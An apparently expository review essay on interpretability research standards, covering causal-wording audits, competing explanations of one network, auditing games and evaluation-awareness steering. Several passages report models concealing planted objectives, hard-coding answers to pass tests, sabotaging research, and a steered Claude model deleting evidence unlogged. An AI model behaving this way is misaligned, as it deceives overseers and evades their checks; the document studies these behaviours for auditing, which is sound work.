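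"Descriptive" has a broader meaning in arguments about baselines, where a descriptive finding can be a claim about causes. Such a claim still needs interventions, controls and a search for rival explanations, so calling a result descriptive may leave a researcher with more work rather than less.

It helps to apply the standards to individual claims instead of whole papers. Zhao and colleagues' paper contained a description that held up and a monitor that did not, so a single verdict on the paper would have been wrong about one of them. A paper can suggest as a hypothesis that a finding might one day help with monitoring, as long as nobody counts the suggestion as evidence of usefulness. Rules like these can still become a formality. Lin and Liu expect some authors to paste in boilerplate about their assumptions, and want reviewers to distinguish it from real discussion of them.

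Even with separate standards for descriptions and tools, a funder can still ask why anyone should pay for descriptions, since a finding can be true and well tested but not worth the money. Google DeepMind's requirement that an interpretation should matter for safety is mostly a judgement about whether the work is worth funding. A safety team can reasonably apply it when choosing projects, but it has no bearing on whether the interpretation is correct.

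### Useful tools with false explanations

Farrell and colleagues used random directions to show that a tool's success on a task does not prove that the description behind it is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even a test of usefulness can mislead researchers if it has no null or uncertainty estimate.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that developers should care about the explanation even when the tool works. They list tools that worked until conditions changed: edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone reworded the question, steering vectors that became unreliable on unfamiliar prompts, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. They think a correct account of what a tool relies on would let developers predict such failures. They apply the same argument to Google DeepMind's proxy tasks, since success on a proxy is weak evidence of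 success on the real goal unless it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail elsewhere.

The argument is sound in principle, but one of their main examples supports it less than they suggest. They attribute the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data to a lack of identifiability. The ordinary probes that Kantamneni and colleagues used for comparison had no guarantee of identifiability either, yet they often did better on the same data. A developer who tested both on new prompts would have chosen correctly without any theory of what the features meant.

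Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this, because they think different tasks need different amounts of certainty about what is in the network. Classifying prompts only requires a method to keep the two classes separable by a straight boundary. Steering requires it to identify the right group of directions for a concept. Editing a single fact without disturbing others is the most demanding task, and requires it to identify the individual elements.

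The explanation also matters more when developers can't test a tool in the conditions where they will rely on it. A company can test a refusal predictor on last week's requests and replace it if it fails, but it can't test a detector for hidden goals on a future model that has such goals and can conceal them. Success on today's models would be reassuring only to the extent that researchers understood what the detector was responding to and had reason to expect the same thing in the future model.

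## Do papers keep the two kinds of claim apart?

Separate standards for descriptions and tools work only if readers can tell which one a paper offers. Many papers seem to offer both. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading AI conferences. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method and 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical effect, so at least 53% did both. The 76% figure doesn't separate papers that tested a use from papers that only mentioned one. Two smaller audits looked more closely at how authors word their claims, though both focused on causal language.

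### Wording and evidence in 186 claims

For a pilot study in *Causality is Key*, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. They placed each claim on the causal ladder twice, once based on the method behind it and once based on its wording.

| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, recording when SAE features are active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
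| 2. Intervention | Switching components off, copying activations between prompts, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "stores", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the method's rung is equal or higher. Suppose researchers can use a probe to read refusal from a model's activations, and they write that the model "encodes" refusal. The method is on rung 1 and the wording is on rung 3, so the gap is 2.

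One claim rested on conceptual analysis and was not scored. Of the other 185, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The wording was one rung too high in 41.1% of claims, typically because authors had intervened on some components and then called them "the circuit". It was two rungs too high in 12.4%. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the pattern.

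A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, following a codebook and five worked examples. People defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning in the examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and decided in advance that it should exceed 0.6. It was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, and all seven models agreed about the wording of only 34.4% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for one model to 65.6% for another. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9%, down from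 53.5% the first time. The choice of annotator therefore creates more uncertainty than the confidence interval shows. Even strong agreement would not prove the models right, because they were trained on much the same literature.

The result also depends on how one reads a few common words. Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist they offer to authors puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. By the checklist, the refusal example has no gap. In a more lenient count, they excused 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases, and the share fell to 47.0%. They also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes", although the annotator's notes mentioned an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 cases.

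Joshi and colleagues say their figure measures "surface-level interpretive risk", meaning what a reader could wrongly take away, and shouldn't count as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Authors often write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" may just mean the one they found. Several groups had independently replicated the findings of one of the worked examples, a paper that described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm.

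Papers about performance matched their evidence best. On average, 35% of a paper's claims had a gap in the seven applied papers, compared with 64% in the sixteen on finding circuits. Joshi and colleagues hold up Kramár and colleagues' paper on probes for Gemini as a model of careful wording. The scale can't show whether people who make tool claims are more careful than people who describe networks, because it detects only exaggerated claims about causes, and a company that oversold a filter without mentioning causes would get a perfect score.

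### Ten papers and their assumptions

Lin and Liu asked whether authors who make causal claims say what those claims depend on. They chose ten papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and the 2022 study of the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. One coder rated each paper on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| A. What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 8 implied a cause, 2 stated one without saying what would establish it, none claimed only an association |
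| B. Does the main text state the assumptions behind the claim? | None had a section for them, 6 discussed them partly, 4 not at all |
| C. Is there a test that could have refuted the claim? | None had a direct test, 3 had a partial one, 7 had neither |
| D. Do the authors treat a good score as proof of the cause? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

On the last dimension, an example of the mistake is showing that steering with an SAE feature changes a model's behaviour and treating this as evidence that the feature is one of the model's basic units. The two papers that avoided the mistake were both about how such tests can mislead.

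The first row is the most relevant to separate standards. In eight of the ten papers, readers had to infer from the abstract whether the claim was causal. The zero in the second row is not very surprising, because Lin and Liu were checking for a section they were proposing themselves, which nobody had asked these authors to write. The six partial discussions show that many authors had thought about their assumptions.

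Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated sections. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly tell whether the main text had such a section. They also disagreed a good deal, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.26 on the second dimension and 0.43 on the fourth. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as treating a score as proof, depending on how they settled the disagreements.

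Lin and Liu chose their ten papers deliberately, not at random, and say they can't estimate how common the problem is. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no dedicated sections would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one. Joshi and colleagues covered many types of paper but had no formal sampling scheme, so the 53.5% they found in their 50 papers may not hold for the field. Neither team scored papers from another science in the same way, so their results can't show whether interpretability researchers use causal words unusually loosely.

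A small sample can still show that something happens. Lin and Liu's ten papers include some of the best known in the field, and readers can check the ratings because Lin and Liu name the papers and publish their reasons. Joshi and colleagues did not publish their list of papers, to avoid singling out authors for a habit they consider widespread.

### Two explanations of one network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), opens with a dispute between two peer-reviewed studies that examined the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and reached different answers. Clear labels would not have prevented the dispute, because both studies plainly set out to describe how the network worked.

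The network receives two reorderings of five items, a and b, and has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, written ρ(a) and ρ(b), and multiplies the two. It then chooses the reordering c for which

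tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

is largest, where tr means the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. With the right answer, c⁻¹ exactly undoes the combined effect of a and b.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case. They concluded that the neurons sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that put the fifth item first. Each neuron helps rule out some cosets, and together the neurons leave only one answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation equally well, and they could not replicate the rest. They also tested their explanation by intervening on the network. For example, when they swapped its encodings of the two inputs, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 1%, as they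 expected.

A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), partly reconciled the two in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Both studies had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons combine. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed turn out to permute a small, fixed set of vectors, which also explains why neurons respond to cosets.

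Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove that a network must reach at least a certain accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives the exact accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove a good lower bound with less computation. Across the 100 networks they trained, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy, while the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks. The new explanation failed completely for about half, many of which did not work as it says. A poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have been too pessimistic. But the team also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests had been weak evidence for the coset explanation.

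Lan and colleagues say that the first two studies were partly correct but "incomparable" because their methods differed. This seems to misdiagnose the problem, since Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier set-up. Two explanations fitted much of the same evidence, and using the same methods would not by itself have fixed that. A task baseline would not have helped either, because the networks solve the task almost perfectly whichever explanation is right. It took a third team, about 20 months after the first paper, to look for what both studies had missed.

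### Reviewing papers after publication

Lan and colleagues propose continuous review, in which researchers go on checking a paper after it appears. They want a public platform with three parts:

- People could post criticisms, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, which now tend to get lost in forum threads and private messages.
- The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them.
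- Software would record which assumptions and results each claim depends on, and alert people who follow the claim if one of them fails.

The platform would supplement peer review, and contributors could build a public record of their reviews. In an invented example of what a review might catch, researchers claim to have found the components that let a model flag possible heart attacks, and their results replicate. But the reviewers notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the reviewers compare "urgent" with the alternative label, several of the components have little or no effect.

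Lan and colleagues answer five objections to drafting standards. The first is that a method only has to work. They reply that somebody still has to define "working" and choose a test that resembles real use. The second and third are that standards might stifle creativity and that good practice is too hard to define. They promise minimal guidelines that people can challenge and remove, and would rather record uncertainty than impose arbitrary thresholds. The fourth is that it is too early. They reply that they are proposing to start drafting, and that a larger field would be harder to organise later. The fifth is that techniques change quickly. They accept this but expect general approaches, such as steering, to last.

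The reply about creativity is the least convincing. Lan and colleagues say that exploration should be the norm while good practice remains unclear, yet their sample guidelines already include random-network controls, several training runs, public benchmarks and tests on unfamiliar data. Each is reasonable for a finished claim, but together they are a lot to ask of someone reporting a first observation. The proposal would be safer for exploratory work if people could post a hypothesis labeled as such and leave most of the list for later.

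The platform also has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues leave open how anyone would enforce the guidelines.

### Who would check?

Lin and Liu would have conferences add their disclosure rules to the checklists that authors already complete when they submit papers. Joshi and colleagues offer their checklist for authors to check their own work and say they don't want it to become a barrier to publication. Lan and colleagues would use AI agents to trace claims, with people checking the results. That should be affordable, since Joshi and colleagues spent only about $139 running eight models over their claims.

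Reliability is a bigger problem. Seven models did not agree well enough on what authors' words meant, and two people often disagreed about whether a remark on limitations counted as stating an assumption. Rejecting papers based on such ratings would be unfair to many authors. A conference could more safely ask authors to label each main claim as a hypothesis or as a claim about association, causation or usefulness. Reviewers could then check whether the evidence supports the stated claim, without having to guess what "encodes" means.

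Other people may use a finding in ways its label doesn't cover. In Orgad and colleagues' example of the store of keys and values, it would make little sense to fault the 2021 paper for not comparing an editing tool with fine-tuning. The people who later built fact editors on that description made the tool claim, so they were responsible for the comparison. Sharkey and colleagues call a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks the highest standard for interpretability tools, and warn that without it researchers may favour methods that work only in easy cases.

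People who build on a description take on its unstated assumptions. For example, a paper may say that a layer "stores" a fact when the experiment showed only that changing the layer affects the answer. An engineer who reads this may expect an edit there to change the answer however the question is worded, and should test that directly. If the description later proved wrong, Lan and colleagues' alerts could prompt the engineer to test the editor again, though it might still work for some other reason.

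## What can test exploratory work before a task baseline applies?

Researchers can check whether a discovery is real and worth more time before they know what it is useful for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets a deadline for finding a task, while Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic leaves the task until the end. Other researchers hide something in a model and see who can find it, or measure how well an explanation can replace the part of the model it describes.

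### A deadline for finding a task

Google DeepMind advises exploratory researchers to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks worth studying for several reasons and resembles important aspects of future systems. Its examples include models that reason at length before they answer, and real cases of deception by models already in use. It excludes toy networks, tiny language models and models in which researchers have planted a behaviour, because findings there may be quirks that don't occur elsewhere. Researchers can still study these models, but the team then expects a more convincing goal and task.

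Researchers next follow their curiosity for a fixed period without thinking about tasks. The team aims to see some promise within two weeks and suggests stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is. When the period ends, researchers look for a proxy task to test their discovery, which they may choose to fit what they found. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or extend it once, with another deadline. The limit of one extension is hard to reconcile with the team's advice that researchers may continue after a check-in as long as they decide to deliberately.

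Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's project shows how exploration can produce a task. They measured how much a reasoning model's predictions differed at each token from those of its base model, the version before reasoning training. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but had not learned when to do it.

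To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have set that task at the start, because it depends on what they had noticed about "Wait". Google DeepMind says baselines still help put the hybrid's score in context. An obvious baseline would be to make the base model backtrack at random moments.

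The team also wants the final test to measure something beyond interpretability's own concepts. For example, it would be unimpressed by evidence that a feature has causal effects and seems, from its examples, to represent awareness of being tested, but more impressed if steering with a vector made from prompts about testing led the model to blackmail people more often.

Choosing the task after exploring makes it easier for researchers to fool themselves. Suppose a discovery is worthless, but each of 20 independent tasks has a 5% chance of seeming to support it. A researcher who tries all 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). To avoid this, researchers can pick the task after exploring but before seeing any results on it, and report the tasks that failed.

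### Exploring first and testing last

Lindsey's five-person team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything on it, including features, probes and steering, until the team understands what is happening. Lindsey finds that objective tasks help little before the final check, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

In one project that Lindsey supervised, Christina Lu and colleagues began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. They spent a month or two without a clear goal, then found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how assistant-like the model was being. This finding gave them their first testable questions, such as whether holding the model at the assistant end would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind's team thinks the project might have gone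 nowhere if Lu and colleagues had looked for tasks from the beginning. A strict two-week limit with one extension might also have ended it.

The evaluation-awareness study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began in a similar way, when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the main test, which used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. In one, the model had been leaking a company's techniques to students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion. The model did nothing misaligned in any of the scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

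The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model and compared the activity of its features early and late in the final stage of training. Features for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activity rose most on these scenarios. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from each vector in turn.

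| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, most effective vector | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often in the main test, but most produced misaligned actions in only 1% to 5% of scenarios or in none. The widely quoted 8% is therefore close to the maximum rather than typical.

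As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same size as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that strong steering in just any direction would have made the model misbehave. The control is less exact for the prompt-based vectors, which the researchers had not adjusted to a common size. One of these vectors worked best, according to Google DeepMind's team.

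Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested and partly because it had really improved, since even the steered model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not rule out that some vectors mixed awareness with ethics, although the contrasting prompts mentioned neither good nor bad behaviour. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the scenario about leaked techniques, the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which unsteered models rarely do when they misbehave. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that something related to awareness affected the model's behaviour, but it does not reliably show how often the model would misbehave if it believed a scenario was real.

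Google DeepMind's team thinks few researchers can copy this approach, for two reasons. Lindsey's team is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model and can use private data, such as training records, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting wherever it looks. It also has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Google DeepMind's team considers both good reasons for relaxing its own rules. Outsiders can check the first more easily than the second, because a team's judgement usually becomes apparent only after its projects have succeeded.

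### Finding what somebody else has hidden

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a goal or behaviour that others have trained into a model. They don't know what it is, so they can't adjust their explanation to fit a known result, and the organisers can check their answer against the right one. In the best-known game, run in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, even by exploiting that system's flaws, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026), though some solutions came close to a text search of the training data.

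Human games are also hard to repeat, because players can't play again after learning the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a game with a single team can't establish how reliable a method is, and that success after the answer is known isn't a blind result.

AI investigators can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the Marks game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on others. Anthropic adds that agents sometimes struggle in ways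 people would not, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person equally.

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

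With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools did not look inside the model:

- Giving the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Forcing the model to begin its answer with chosen words raised it to 51.6%.

In all three, a second AI model generated a wide range of prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat.

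Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. SAEs helped little overall but sometimes helped a great deal. On one model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat and eight times with an SAE, whose features suggested asking about AI policy. Plain-text completion with generated prompts succeeded 15 times.

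An investigator can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool finds it. One model had learned to hard-code answers so that its programs passed tests. An SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A poor score in an auditing game may therefore be due to the investigator as much as the tool.

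Investigators can also succeed by accusing every model, so an auditing game needs innocent models as a control. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs among five models and accused neither of the other two. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this game was easier than the one Marks and colleagues ran.

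### What does looking inside add?

A tool that reads a model's internals can seem useful on a task that the investigator could have solved by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight was low, logging was off and a risk score was above 70. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the tool's output, and predicted that model's other decisions.

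When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, methods that estimate how strongly each input affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of these two methods mostly reflected what was in the input, rather than which parts of it determined the answer.

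They also proved a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's answer to a new input X. If A is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information listed, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures what the tool reveals about the answer beyond what the investigator could already work out. If it reveals nothing new, the gain is zero. But this applies to a perfect investigator. A real one can overlook something in plain sight, and a tool may help by drawing attention to it, as an SAE did when Smith and colleagues noticed the question marks in their data. For exploratory work, that is a real benefit.

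All these models had planted behaviours, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for surprising responses and test explanations by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the original names had misled the model.

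Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second AI model to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. This predictor could read the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including SAEs. None of the tools improved predictions overall, whether the predictor came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The tools helped with some answers, but these gains were offset by cases where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without indicating that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

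The same kinds of tool had helped in auditing games, so success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. The two tests may also measure different skills, one being finding a hidden goal and the other predicting the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because a predictor using them could come close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore not evidence against those methods.

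This kind of test suits descriptive findings well because they don't need to have a practical use to be tested this way. It can also measure whether a prediction is non-trivial, as Google DeepMind's standard for understanding requires. If someone who has read only the conversation predicts the effect just as well, the interpretation has added nothing to the prediction.

### Scoring the explanation itself

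Leo Gao wants to measure understanding more directly, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes two kinds of test. In the test for features, researchers replace each feature's real activity with activity simulated from a written explanation of it, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. If the explanation is right, the model should work about as well as before.

One way to score the result is

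score = (L_removed − L_simulated) / (L_removed − L_original)

where L is the model's loss, or how wrong its predictions are. Suppose that the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 3.0 when researchers remove the activity, and is 2.4 with the simulated values. The score is then 0.6, so the explanation has restored 60% of what was lost. An explanation no better than removing the activity would score zero.

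For circuits, Gao suggests a demanding test called causal scrubbing. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies the change shouldn't matter, and check whether the model still behaves the same. This catches explanations that leave something out. Passing the test doesn't ensure that anyone understands the circuit, because the whole network would pass as an explanation of itself. Researchers therefore have to report a circuit's size along with its score. They also have to say how they chose it, since Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen parts of the new, simpler models are much harder to interpret than the circuits his team selected.

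Gao says that the strongest tests anyone can devise give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". Researchers have to use weaker tests for now, because a test that every method fails can't show which method is better. Progress then means scoring well on harder and harder tests. Gao notes that the incentive to pass harder tests can be weak, because the resulting circuit may look no more impressive than older ones. Gao wants the field to value rigour more, which would depend a good deal on reviewers.

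These tests don't need a rival method or a practical task, so they are among the few that researchers can apply to purely descriptive work from the start. Google DeepMind's team, given its experience with reconstruction errors, would still ask for results on tasks. Like reconstruction errors, Gao's tests are a weak measure of usefulness, because an explanation that scores 0.6 may have missed the behaviour a safety team cares about.

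The commenter on Gao's essay who doubted that understanding could ever be complete considered three versions of the goal. A person can't hold every detail of a model in mind, because the model has absorbed too much detail from the world. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't solve this, because certainty about any answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model. Researchers could settle for good arguments instead of certainty, but even those are difficult to make when models compensate for damage. The commenter also wondered what would then distinguish this "ambitious" work from the pragmatic kind.

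The objection is convincing against the goal of complete understanding, which Gao admits may be impossible. It is weaker against the tests, because researchers can tell that one explanation is more complete than another without expecting either to be perfect. The commenter also wanted the work to continue, partly because its results seemed more likely to apply to very different future AI systems. Another commenter thought people should judge such research by where it could lead after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, rather than by how limited it seems now.

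### Can researchers game any test?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this applies to proxy tasks, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions. Its main answer is that researchers should keep looking for ways their own proxies fail. They should ask how the task could differ from what they care about, and try the method on different data. They should also keep the real goal in mind, and replace the task if success on it would no longer convince them they were getting closer to that goal.

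This is sensible, but it relies on researchers to think of the ways a proxy could fail. If they choose the task late, as in an exploratory project, they at least have little opportunity to tune their work to it.

Researchers can also vary the test. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on four types of model. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, although several had looked excellent on the easiest. Researchers who had developed their tools only on the easiest models would have been far too confident in them.

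People disagree about whether natural or artificial tests are better proxies. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay favoured artificial ones, because future models will differ from today's in ways that researchers can imitate. For example, forcing a model to begin its answer with chosen words works well now, but a more capable model might recognise this. Researchers could train a current model to expect it and see which methods still work. Google DeepMind's side replied that such models are useful for testing one narrow prediction, but that people who explore them freely may discover only what the training happened to put there. On that view, a researcher might look for phenomena in an ordinary model, then use an artificial one to test whether a method would survive a particular change.

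## Do baseline requirements in fact suppress exploratory work?

People who fear that baseline requirements stifle exploration predict that the requirements will lead researchers to abandon some projects and never start others. A direct test would need a conference or funder that introduced such a requirement, a similar one that didn't, and a record of what researchers proposed to each. No such comparison seems to exist for interpretability. The available evidence, none of which covers projects that were never started, consists of one clear argument, the written rules of conferences and journals, a citation study and survey from 2024, and psychologists' experience with a different reform.

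### How a baseline could crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), by the blogger yogesh, gives the clearest account of the mechanism. It imagines two scoreboards. One records whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and the other records whether a method improved a chosen measure, such as how well a monitor catches deception. Google DeepMind's approach is supposed to keep both. But yogesh expects the second to take over, because it is easier to agree that a number has improved than that somebody has learned something.

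The argument also depends on interpretability taking more work than prompting. Researchers who study a model's internals have to collect activations, train probes or SAEs and interpret what they find, while a rival who writes a good prompt does none of this. If a funder judges both by the same metric, only the interpretability projects that beat the prompt will survive, whether or not they taught anybody anything. In yogesh's view, such researchers improve the metric more slowly than people who ignore the internals, and they can't follow up an interesting finding that doesn't improve it.

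This can happen even when nobody is hostile to exploration. A funder who looked only at the second scoreboard would have dropped Zhao and colleagues' work on refusal because its monitor was weak, and would have lost a sound description as a result.

The example in yogesh's own post is less convincing. In May 2026 Anthropic presented natural language autoencoders, for which researchers train Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the translator could describe things that aren't there, so yogesh thinks the method may fail on both scoreboards. That worry is reasonable, but if it is right, the method can't be an example of research that survived by beating a baseline. The post also has no example of a project that somebody dropped for failing to beat one.

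The post also makes Google DeepMind's rules sound stricter than they are, since a tested prediction can satisfy them. But yogesh has some reason to expect one measure of success to dominate, because the team prefers contributions to method.

### What conferences and journals ask for

Reviewers are the people most likely to enforce a baseline requirement, because academics need publications, but the written guidance for 2026 mostly doesn't instruct them to.

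In April, NeurIPS (2026) announced that authors would assign each main-track paper to one of five contribution types, and that reviewers would interpret the same criteria differently for each. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS explicitly asks for baseline comparisons in only one type, Use-Inspired, which covers work on a specific real-world application. New methods in that category should be compared with both standard machine learning baselines and whatever people working on the application already use. Theory papers need no experiments. Most papers fall under General, where reviewers consider whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work and whether it advances understanding "in a demonstrable way".

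The Concept & Feasibility type is for ideas too large to validate in one paper. NeurIPS gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design whose inventors reported promising results on tasks based on handwritten digits and left much else untested. The type may suit exploratory interpretability less well than its description suggests, because reviewers are supposed to demand highly novel ideas that could change the field, along with strong support for every claim. NeurIPS contrasts these papers with workshop papers, whose ideas may be only partly supported. The Negative Results type requires a surprising result and a deeper analysis, so a report that a new kind of feature lost to a probe would not be enough.

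A careful description of a new circuit would therefore probably go under General. Reviewers cannot change a paper's type, so they can't move a descriptive paper into the category that requires baselines.

ICML, another leading AI conference, tells reviewers to judge a paper's soundness separately from its impact, and it counts improved understanding as a form of originality. But its review form lists "weak evaluation" as a reason to reject a paper. A reviewer who believes that every proper evaluation includes a task baseline could reject a descriptive finding for lacking one without breaking any rule.

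The journal TMLR comes closest to having separate standards for descriptions and tools. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They may not reject a paper for failing to set a new benchmark record. If the evidence falls short, authors can reduce their claims instead of running more experiments. Under this rule, Zhao and colleagues could have answered criticism of their monitor by withdrawing it and keeping the description.

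Guidance elsewhere is mixed. The ICLR conference tells reviewers that a valuable paper need not have state-of-the-art results. The review form for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists well-supported improvements with "appropriate baselines/statistics" and strong theoretical insight as examples of significant contributions. In its reviewer guide, JMLR asks whether authors have shown that their work is useful on a significant problem, but only "if appropriate".

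Excusing a paper from matching the state of the art does not excuse it from beating simple baselines, which is all that many critics of interpretability ask. A method can fall well short of the best known result and still beat logistic regression. None of these guidelines requires a descriptive paper to include simple baselines or exempts it from doing so. Individual reviewers decide, and it is hard to find out how. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so even someone who read every public review would miss many of the relevant cases.

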